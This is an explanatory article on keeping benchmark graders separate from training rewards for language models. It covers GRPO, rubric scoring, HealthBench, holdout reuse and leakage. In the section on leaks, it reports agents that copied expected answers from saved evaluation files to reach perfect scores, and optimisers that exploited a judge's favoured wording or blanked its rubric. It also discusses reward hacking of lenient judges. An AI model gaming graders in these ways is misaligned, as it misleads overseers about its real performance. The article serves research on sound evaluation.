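# Keeping Evaluation Graders Separate from Training Rewards

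## Models, rewards, judges and rubrics

Developers of large language models use automatic graders for two jobs. During training, a grader scores the model's responses, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. After training, a grader scores the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and the developers publish the result. The grader in both jobs is usually another language model when a question has many acceptable answers, as with a request for medical advice. If the two graders have something in common, such as the same underlying model or marking criteria, the published score can rise without the responses getting better. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some keep the second grader and its criteria hidden from training. Others train on them and disclose it, or put more weight on finding graders whose mistakes are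 independent.

The *policy* is the model being trained. It takes a prompt and produces responses, each with some probability. *Adaptation* is any change to a deployed model, or to the program around it, meant to improve results on a target task. The change can be to the model's weights, prompts, memory or tools. The *training judge* produces the scores used as the reward during adaptation. The *reporting grader* is the judge, with its instructions and criteria, that produces the published score.

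### How a score changes a model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced the training method that many rubric experiments now use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy first produces a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. A grader gives each response a reward $r_i$. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an *advantage*:

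$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response that scores above the group mean has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. A response below the mean has a negative advantage, and the update makes its tokens less likely. Training also caps how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drifting far from a reference model, usually the model the policy started as.

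Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the judge is too lenient and adds 0.3 to all four scores, the advantages don't change, so the error inflates a published score but doesn't distort training. If it adds 0.3 only to the first response, perhaps because that one is longest, the advantages become roughly +0.3, −0.9, −0.9 and +1.5. Training then reinforces the worst response and discourages two better ones, so the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

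Dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which the scores vary little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With a noisy judge, a small spread may be only noise, which the division then amplifies.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares a final answer with a stored one and returns 1 for an exact match. For code, the equivalent is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known cases. Researchers call such rewards in mathematics and programming *verifiable* because computing them requires no judgment of quality.

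Most questions people ask a chatbot have no stored answer to compare the response with. One option is to use a *reward model*, a network that learns from many human comparisons of two responses to predict which one people would prefer. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such models tend to rely too heavily on length, formatting quirks and the annotators' biases. Another option is to prompt a general language model to act as a judge and rate a response, say from 1 to 10. The judge can be given only the prompt and response, or also a reference answer or a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that particular question.

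Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, under each of these arrangements, using about 3,500 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench, and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 23.9% with a bare rating as reward, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and 34.8% when the judge had a physician-written rubric. With rubrics written by a language model, it scored 35.9% if that model could consult reference answers and 32.0% if it could not. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so the comparison favours policies trained on rubrics. Rubrics also improved on the bare rating in a multiple-choice science test, but by less, up to 7% in relative terms.

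### Scoring with a rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging performance along several dimensions. An *official rubric* comes from a benchmark's creators. The adapting system writes a *self-generated rubric* for itself, from the prompt and its own responses.

In the HealthBench convention, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, also use as a training reward, each criterion $j$ carries a number of points $w_j$, positive for something desirable and negative for something harmful. The judge returns $z_j = 1$ if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. The score is

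$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The denominator counts only positive points, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1. A negative criterion is "met" when the bad behaviour is present. The following example is an invented rubric for a parent who writes that a baby has a fever.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
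| Tells the parent to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old | +8 | met | not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | +4 | not met | met |
| Gives a dose of medicine without asking the baby's weight | −6 | met | not met |
| Score | | (8 − 6) / 12 = 0.17 | 4 / 12 = 0.33 |

Response B scores higher, although it leaves out the most important advice. If the judge gets just one of six verdicts wrong by overlooking the dose in response A, A's score rises to 8/12, or 0.67, and A outscores B. In a group of two, GRPO would then train the policy towards A.

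Sums of this kind also let a response that misses a critical criterion make up the lost points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, calls this compensation.

Variants of the formula matter more for published numbers than for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each negative criterion that a response avoids, and divides by the total of all points regardless of sign. Response A then scores 0.44, response B scores 0.56, and a blank page scores 0.33 instead of the 0 it gets under the HealthBench formula. For any single prompt, this variant only shifts and rescales the HealthBench score, and the GRPO advantage cancels both changes, so the policy would learn the same thing from either formula.

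According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead clips every response's reward during training. A harmful response and a useless one can then both earn 0, so the policy gets no signal to prefer the useless one.

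Any such reward is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the quality people want. Researchers check it against a *reference score* from a stronger or more independent grader, though this score can also be wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### HealthBench and ResearchQA

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 conversations, most with several turns, between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, counts 48,562 distinct grading criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote for the individual conversations. The criteria cover accuracy,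 completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the model follows instructions. The median conversation has about 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench's design with that of its own Chinese clinical benchmark.

Two HealthBench subsets appear often. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations covered by 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated, such as making a proper emergency referral.

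The official grader for reporting HealthBench scores is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and changing the grader changes the score a great deal. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had three graders mark Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147 and Kimi-K2-Instruct gave it 0.250. Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288, nearly double the official figure, with no further training. Graders also differ in which criteria they mark strictly. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical models, found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under a single grader and does not compare its scores with published ones, which seems the right rule for everyone.

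Human graders don't provide a fixed standard either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time in OpenAI's set of 29,511 cases, where two to five physicians each judged whether a response met a consensus criterion.

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests answers to scholarly questions. GPT-4.1-mini produced its 21,400 questions, which span 75 fields, from sections of survey articles, which summarise the literature on a topic. It also produced a reference answer and a rubric of up to eight items for each question. About 61% of the rubric items come from the survey, and the rest from the model's own knowledge. The judge scores from 0 to 4 how fully an answer covers each item, and the benchmark reports the average as a percentage called coverage. The questions are split into 16,900 for training, 703 for validation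 and 3,700 for testing.

Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, checked samples and thought that 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. The judge, again GPT-4.1-mini, marked 26.0% of items as completely covered, while the annotators marked 12.3%, although the two differed by only 0.11 points on average. The coverage score does not penalize padding. When Yifei and colleagues removed their 250-word guideline, the best system's answers grew from 267 words to 1,431 and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%.

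### What can pass from evaluation to training

Five things can pass from an evaluation into the training that precedes it. *Leakage* is any route by which information from the reporting grader, its rubric or its labels reaches adaptation. The test prompts alone also reveal some information, though less than the grader, rubric or labels do.

| What passes | What it would let a policy learn | What stays hidden |
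|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which questions will come up, so that training can concentrate on them | What a good answer contains and how the grader marks it |
| Reference answers | The content and style of an approved answer, and part of the rubric if its authors drew on those answers | Points, penalties and the grader's leniencies |
| Rubric text | What earns or loses points on each question, and by omission what costs nothing | How strictly the grader applies each criterion |
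| Judge model | What this grader accepts as meeting a criterion, including what it accepts wrongly | The official criteria, if training used others |
| Scores | Which of its own responses the grader prefers and, with enough scores, the joint effect of rubric and judge | The reasons behind each score |

Each of these routes can be open or closed independently of the others, and published experiments have tried several combinations. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens only the first. Its policy trains on the test prompts, while frozen copies of the starting model write the rubrics and judge the responses. A hidden grader then scores new responses to the same prompts. This *transductive evaluation* measures how well a system adapts to a known set of questions. Testing whether the improvement carries over to other questions requires a separate set.

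The value of reference answers is harder to measure. ResearchQA offers a small natural test, because systems that search the web can find the survey a rubric came from. Answers that cited the source survey had coverage about 1.1 points higher overall, but coverage rose in only eight of the thirteen systems that cited such surveys and fell in the other five. These systems found the surveys while answering and did not train on them, so the result is weak evidence of what repeated training on reference answers would do.

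Evaluation rubrics can leak into training in a weaker form, through rubrics for similar questions. Ye and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with their official rubrics and tested on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard. They did not train on the test rubrics, but the same group of physicians wrote both sets, and a policy can learn what such rubrics generally reward.

Training and evaluation can share a judge even when their rubrics differ. In the main medical experiment of Gunjal and colleagues, the training prompts and rubrics came from outside HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench responses. Plesner and colleagues instead trained with official HealthBench rubrics and kept the three models that graded the final policies out of training.

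A grader's influence on training is easiest to overlook when it comes through scores. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 GPT-4.1 verdicts from earlier evaluations to one of their training sets, and GPT-4.1 also graded their main results. The extra data helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 32-billion-parameter one. Scores can also influence a model without entering a reward, as when a developer trains ten versions and publishes the one that the reporting grader scores highest. Wang and colleagues therefore forbid using a grader even to select training prompts.

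## The case for hiding the reporting grader and the official rubric

Wang and colleagues' ban on using a grader even to choose training prompts follows from the principle that a grader measures quality only while nobody has fitted anything to it. A teacher who drills a class on the exam paper can no longer tell from the marks how well the class knows the subject, however good the paper is. An official rubric or a reporting grader loses its value in the same way once its contents or scores start to shape the policy. This is true even if the grader is unbiased and hard to fool. Computer scientists worked out the details for ordinary test sets, where each response is checked against a stored answer.

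### How a test set wears out

The usual way to measure a model's accuracy is to test it on a *holdout*, a set of cases not used in training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the estimate is valid because the model is independent of the holdout. Any holdout has chance quirks, such as too many questions on a topic the model happens to know, but these are as likely to hurt an independent model as to help it. Once a developer uses the score to make a decision about the model, that independence is lost, and the decision will tend to favour models that the quirks help.

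Picking the best of several models is the simplest case. Suppose a developer saves 30 equally good checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different points in training. Each measured score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 30 scores will be, on average, 2.04 points above the true quality. This overestimate is about 1.5 points with 10 checkpoints and about 2.5 with 100. If the developer scores the winner again on fresh prompts, the advantage disappears.

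Noise of about this size is typical. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.95 points. The checkpoints all answer the same prompts, so they share some of that noise, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. The inflation in a real comparison is therefore somewhat smaller than the example suggests.

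If a developer reports choosing from 30 checkpoints, readers can correct for the selection. Dwork and colleagues point out that this is easy only when the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any scores. In practice each result influences the next experiment, for example when a developer tunes a setting or decides when to stop training. They call this *adaptive* analysis, and it can distort a score much more than picking the best candidate does. Suppose someone tosses coins to fill in 101 answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet will score about 54%. Then, knowing only the 101 scores and none of the correct answers, that person reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and answers each question by a majority vote of all the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other.

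Dwork and colleagues give a way to count the cost of each answer. Let $\beta$ be the most that the chance of a badly wrong estimate can be for a model chosen in advance. If $k$ bits are enough to write down all the feedback the developer has received, the feedback could have taken at most $2^k$ forms, and each form might lead to a different next model. The chance that the test misleads about the model the developer actually builds is then at most

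$$2^k \beta$$

For scores between 0 and 1 on $n$ independently drawn prompts, $\beta = 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$, where $\tau$ is the tolerated error. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, $\beta$ is about 1.35%. A score rounded to a whole percentage point can take 101 values, so each answer multiplies the bound by 101. After one answer it is about 136%, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. With 5,000 prompts, the size of the full HealthBench, the bound is 0.3% after four answers, 29% after five, and over 100% after six.

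These are worst-case figures, and a developer who makes modest use of each score will not ruin a test by checking it six times. But each score returned multiplies the bound, and only new prompts lower it again.

Dwork and colleagues propose releasing as little information about the holdout as possible. The developer can query the holdout only through their algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average, which the developer already had. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The number of queries it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the budget grows more slowly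 than the square of that size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied the idea to the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the guarantee again comes from counting how many bits it takes to describe what the leaderboard has released. Extra accounts weaken the guarantee, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Many teams that query the same benchmark and read each other's results are similar to one entrant with many accounts. HealthBench and ResearchQA don't restrict scores as *The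 Ladder* does, and anyone can run the grader as often as they can pay for it.

These results alone don't justify hiding a judge, because the theorems deal with chance errors in a finite set of prompts, and a judge also makes systematic errors. If a judge overrates long answers, it will overrate them on new prompts too, and Thresholdout would return the inflated average without warning. A policy that has learned to benefit from its training judge's mistakes will keep benefiting wherever that judge grades it, so fresh prompts can't reveal the problem. A grader kept out of training might reveal it, if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

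### Keeping the grader out of the loop

Several research groups wrote the principle into their methods in 2026. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what adaptation may and may not use. Test-Time Harness Evolution leaves the language model's weights alone and rewrites its *harness*, the program that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and checks its output. The system receives a batch of test tasks without answers and runs the current harness on them. Copies of the same model then revise the harness code over several rounds, using records of its runs that include error messages, tool outputs and results on any tests that the task itself makes public. Another copy picks one of the revised programs.

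Nie and colleagues hide final-answer labels, reference solutions, hidden-test results and final evaluation scores from every component of the system. After the system commits to a harness, they grade the outputs it has already produced. They don't let it run or choose again, and they pass nothing from the grading to the next batch.

On 50 hard questions from BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 48.7%, averaged over three runs. On claw-eval, a set of office tasks that a model grades by rubric, the score rose from 48.9 to 69.4, with the grader switched off throughout adaptation. A smaller test suggests that the changes also help on questions other than those that prompted them. Nie and colleagues developed a harness on questions about three databases, froze it, and tested it on 20 questions about four other databases. It answered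 10 correctly, and the original harness answered 2.

The same experiments show how much a leak could inflate a score. In one BIRD run, the programs the system selected answered 25 of the 50 questions correctly. If someone had used the labels to choose among the final candidates for each batch, the total would have been 32. That leak would have raised the published figure from 50% to 64% without improving any of the candidate programs.

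Labels did influence which tasks were in the test. Nie and colleagues drew the BIRD questions from those the baseline harness had repeatedly missed, and the claw-eval tasks from those on which it scored below 0.60. None of this label information reached the adaptation loop, but a test built from the baseline's failures will favor almost any alternative. The size of the gain therefore applies to these subsets and not to the full benchmarks, as Nie and colleagues say of BIRD.

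Rubric-based training can involve several rubrics at once, and it is easy to lose track of which one grades the published result. In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. They distinguish four kinds of rubric by source, purpose and access.

| Rubric | Who writes it | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
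| Planning | The policy, before it searches | Guides the search and the writing | Part of the response; the training judge may draw on it for ideas |
| Scoring | The training judge, which adds to criteria from the training data | Supplies the reward | The same criteria apply to every response to a question |
| Reflection | The policy, from the question and one finished attempt | Guides later attempts | Enters the policy's prompt when retrieval is on |
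| Benchmark evaluation | The benchmark's authors | Grades the published result | Withheld from the policy |

The policy never earns reward just for satisfying its own planning rubric, because it could then raise its score by writing an easy one. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's HealthBench score from 39.0 to 49.3 and its ResearchQA score from 71.8 to 74.5, although the policy had no access to either benchmark's criteria.

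Even when the policy can't see the grading criteria, the people training it can still see its scores. Li and colleagues compared training recipes by evaluating five runs at six checkpoints each, on a fixed sample of 100 questions per benchmark. This is 30 evaluations, as in the example above, but on far fewer prompts, so the scores are noisier. A developer who chose a model from such a comparison and then published its score on the same questions would inflate the result without breaking any rule in the table. Fixing the number of training steps before looking at any benchmark score would prevent this. Tuning the settings of a supposedly label-free method against labels can inflate results in the same way.

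A rule that keeps scores out of training also needs a way to check that they stayed out. *PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for a counselling agent that keeps learning while it talks to simulated clients. During adaptation, Qwen3-32B compares the agent's candidate replies, and a different model, Gemini-3-Flash, grades the finished transcripts for publication. The agent stores what it learns in several places, including a memory for each client, a table of how well each counselling skill works for that client, a store of preferred replies, and a small set of trainable weights.

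Yan and colleagues check whether an external score has entered a prompt, a skill value, the store of preferred replies or the loss that updates the weights. They do this by auditing the *write paths*, the routes by which a score could get there. Logs record the order of calls and the policy version behind each transcript, so the separation can be verified. The system is also not allowed to fill in a missing internal judgment with an external score.

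The audit can show how scores changed, but not that the two judges are independent. Yan and colleagues had both judges score 1,468 sessions. The rank correlation between the judges' scores ranged from 0.480 to 0.632 across four measures, and Qwen3-32B scored general counselling quality about 2 points higher on average than Gemini-3-Flash. If the correlation were close to 1, hiding Gemini-3-Flash would achieve very little, because the policy would be training on a near copy of it. The scored clients are also the ones the agent learns from, so the results don't show that the improvement would carry over to new clients.

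In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison, using agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The benchmark uses fixed rules to decide whether a task succeeded. They trained some policies on those rules and others on scores from a separate model judge. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the starting model, the policies trained on the rules succeeded on 56.2% of training tasks and 30.2% of held-out tasks, compared with 48.9% and 31.6% for those trained on the judge. Averaged over two starting models, the separate judge led by 3.3 points on held-out tasks, with a standard error of about 1.15, so success on the training tasks would have ranked the two rewards in the wrong order.

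This supports separation only modestly, since each domain had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. Separation alone was also not enough. With Qwen3-VL-8B, policies trained with two other model judges succeeded on only about 25% of held-out tasks, well below the policies trained on the rules.

### Leaks that a protocol can miss

A protocol that blocks every leak its designers think of can still miss one. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In early runs, the agents could read files, and they found and copied the expected answers from saved outputs of previous evaluations left in their workspace. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, but the same system passed only 68.1% in a clean workspace without file access. Across six suites, the contaminated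 runs all reached 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the test exposed the contamination. The expected answer for one of the 47 cases treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce, yet the contaminated runs passed that case. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

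In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser that was rewriting an agent's prompt found the vocabulary that a judge favoured in explanations. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Keeping only the edits that scored well was enough to find the judge's preferences, even though nothing in the edit history had pointed to them. Keeping a grader's rubric secret while passing on its scores therefore still lets an optimiser exploit most of the grader's weaknesses.

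It can also be hard to tell what counts as part of a grader. In a prototype that tuned a judge to match human ratings of code, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge's output no longer had the expected format, so the scoring program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because human ratings happened to average close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the ruined prompt as the best candidate. The default score had become part of the grader without anyone having thought of it that way.

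Wahi's main safeguard against overfitting is a frozen holdout. The system splits each larger suite once, shows the prompt-writing components only the training cases, and takes only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. In the largest suite, the training pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the held-out rate by 10.5, which suggests a real improvement. But the holdout had only 19 cases, and according to Dwork and colleagues, even that single number becomes less valid each time someone looks at it and acts on it. The evidence is a practitioner's report of single runs on suites of 9 to 100 cases, but the 32-point gap from copied answers is too large for those weaknesses to explain.

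Telling agents not to look for the answers would be weak protection if they search their own workspace, as the agents in the contract suite did. Wahi's later design instead runs the tested agents in sealed workspaces and gives the components that write and review prompts no tools or file system access, so they can't find the answers.

### Secrecy and replication

One objection to keeping the grader secret is that outsiders can't repeat measurements made with it or find its mistakes. Graders do contain mistakes, as the case about the full stop shows.

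A grader can be public as long as the adaptation process, which changes the policy, can't access it. Nie and colleagues used public benchmarks and released their code, so others can run the same procedure, check which files and scores each component can access, and apply the same grading. SERPO's hidden graders are likewise hidden from adaptation. If the outputs are saved, anyone who doubts the official grader can also grade the same responses with another one.

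This answers most of the objection, but a published rubric can influence training in ways that a rule about adaptation doesn't cover. A researcher who has read the official rubric may write training prompts that reflect it, perhaps without noticing, and no log will record that. Public rubrics can also end up in the text companies use to train later models, long before any adaptation starts. Nie and colleagues dealt with this for programming tasks by using problems published after their model's training cutoff. That works for a benchmark that keeps adding questions, but HealthBench is a fixed set of conversations from 2025.

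On a fixed public benchmark, the difference between a policy's scores before and after adaptation is safer to rely on than either score alone. Both versions come from the same starting model, so much of the effect of what that model had already learned about the benchmark should cancel. Some may remain, because adaptation could teach the policy to make better use of a rubric it has partly memorised.

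## The case for training openly on the official rubric or grader

An official rubric may be the best description of a good answer that anyone has written. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, for example, to record what a sound reply to each conversation should contain. A developer who keeps these criteria out of training has to use something that may be worse, such as a bare rating or a rubric written by a model. Supporters of open training therefore want the policy to learn directly from the official rubric. They think a test is fair as long as its prompts are new and the developer honestly states what the training used. Similarly, learner drivers know the examiner's checklist and practise every item on it, but the test still means something because the route is new.

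Researchers who train models on mathematics already use the same program in training and testing to compare final answers with stored ones, and the result counts as fair if the test problems are new. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a special case of rubric scoring, in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the stored one. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, which is the usual reward in mathematics. A general rule against sharing graders would forbid that reward too.

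The comparison with mathematics is weakest where the grader has to decide whether a response meets a criterion. A program that compares two numbers makes few mistakes and is unaffected by a confident tone, but a model judge is easier to satisfy. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a new stent who wants to know how often to come back for checkups, and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only said that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it the points anyway.

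Fan and Yoon tested how common such errors are. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. A mathematics checker with a similar error rate would be useless, although GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the content it was supposed to remove.

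### Training on part of a benchmark and testing on the rest

HealthBench has no official training set, so researchers split its conversations themselves. The HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues supports using rubrics for training. A policy trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, far above the 20.4% of a policy trained to imitate expert answers. The official wording doesn't seem essential, though, since training on rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers worked slightly better. Hiding the official rubric may therefore do little harm to training if good reference answers are available.

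Imitation also failed badly for Ye and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-32B on the HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard and tested it on HealthBench Hard. Fine-tuning on HealthBench's ideal answers lowered the model's score from 0.199 to almost zero, with Kimi-K2-Instruct as the grader. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics, with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as the training judge, raised the score from 0.147 to 0.446, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

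In the self-rewarding version, the policy grades its own responses against the official rubric, one criterion at a time, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. This version scored 0.500 when graded by GPT-4.1, compared with 0.462 for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training runs, so the policy learning to grade itself generously can't be the only reason for the higher score. Ye and colleagues also found no decline during training in how well the policy's verdicts matched those of physicians. However, the responses got longer until they hit the length limit, and they became less concise and harder to read.

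Fan and Yoon divided HealthBench in the same way. They trained outside HealthBench Hard using the official physician criteria and point values, with GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge, and used GPT-5.5 to grade the test. They report only the accuracy part of the score, which ordinary GRPO raised from 8.83 to 10.56 for Qwen3-4B and from 4.24 to 7.15 for Qwen3-8B.

Their own method, MetaRubric, reached 13.02 and 10.34. Its judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts as the score for that criterion, so a response that leaves out the required content gets nothing for it.

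Between training stages, the method also rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the model keeps failing. When Fan and Yoon turned off both steps for Qwen3-4B, its score fell by 3.17 points. So even criteria written by physicians could be made clearer, which counts against the idea that the official rubric already specifies what is wanted. But a fresh copy of the model trained on the final, improved rubric scored only 9.04, so better wording alone was not enough. Each figure comes from a single training run.

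Training on rubrics can also produce improvements that don't depend on a judge's opinion. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with rubrics on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that experts have answered yes, no or maybe. The model's accuracy on the 500 test questions rose from 44.2% to 70.0% with ordinary GRPO. The training rubrics contained the correct answer to each training question, so this result is close to the mathematics case and is weaker evidence about open-ended advice.

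In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a larger scale. They had a model write about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric, from scientific and technical documents, and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the passage behind each question, but the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did not. The same judge graded both training and test answers. On the test questions, the policy's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%.

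Bhattarai and colleagues also ran four standard tests that need no judge. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two versions of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The original model scored about 25% on GPQA, the same as guessing among four options, so some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The average gain on the four tests was 5.1 points, compared with 45.6 on the rubric test. The scales aren't comparable, but the gap is wide enough that much of the rubric gain could come from the policy learning the judge's habits. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out score can't rule this out, because they have not yet compared the judge with other judges or with people.

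Some researchers deliberately use the same judge for training and evaluation to make a comparison fair. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) proposes a method that learns from rubrics by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output, and compares this method with GRPO. GPT-4.1 provides GRPO's reward and also judges the final evaluation, so that a mismatch between judges doesn't put GRPO at a disadvantage. Any inflation from the shared judge should then help GRPO, which would make a win for the new method more convincing.

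| Work | Trained on | Tested on | Training judge | Reporting grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, smaller experiment | About 3,500 HealthBench conversations | 1,000 others | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Ye and colleagues | 4,000 outside HealthBench Hard | 1,000 in HealthBench Hard | The policy itself | GPT-4.1 |
| Fan and Yoon | Conversations outside HealthBench Hard | 1,000 in HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
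| *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, GRPO baseline | 2,000 HealthBench conversations | 2,500 others | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | 70% of about 100,000 generated questions | 15% | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B |

Other recent work follows the same pattern. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly splits HealthBench into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) splits it 4,500 to 500 and divides a writing benchmark and a legal one in similar proportions. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), the baseline trains on the same points formula that produces one of the reported scores.

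Splitting the prompts doesn't fully separate the criteria. HealthBench's consensus criteria recur across most of its conversations, so after a random split, the policy will still be graded on many of the criteria it trained on, even when the prompts are new. Supporters of open training can accept this overlap, since a proper emergency referral is worth teaching wherever it comes up.

Regrading the same outputs with a second judge takes much less compute than training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated its HealthBench evaluation of GPT-5 with OpenAI's o3 alongside GPT-4.1 as judges and reached the same conclusions. For GPT-5 without any added rubric, the two judges' scores differed by less than 0.01 on each of five qualities. This shows that two judges from one company can agree about a model when neither was used to train it in this study. It is weaker evidence that they would agree about a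 policy trained for thousands of steps to score well with one of them.

### Reused test sets have misled less than feared

Supporters of open training can also point to two large studies of public test sets. The studies found that years of open competition on one test set did little to undermine its scores, even though the worst-case theory of reused holdouts suggests that the scores should have become meaningless.

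Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran old and new models on the fresh images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop looks like overfitting, but it could have other causes. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error rate on the old test set $S$ and on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

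$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates on the whole populations of images from which the old and new test sets were drawn. The first bracket is the effect of fitting to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance.

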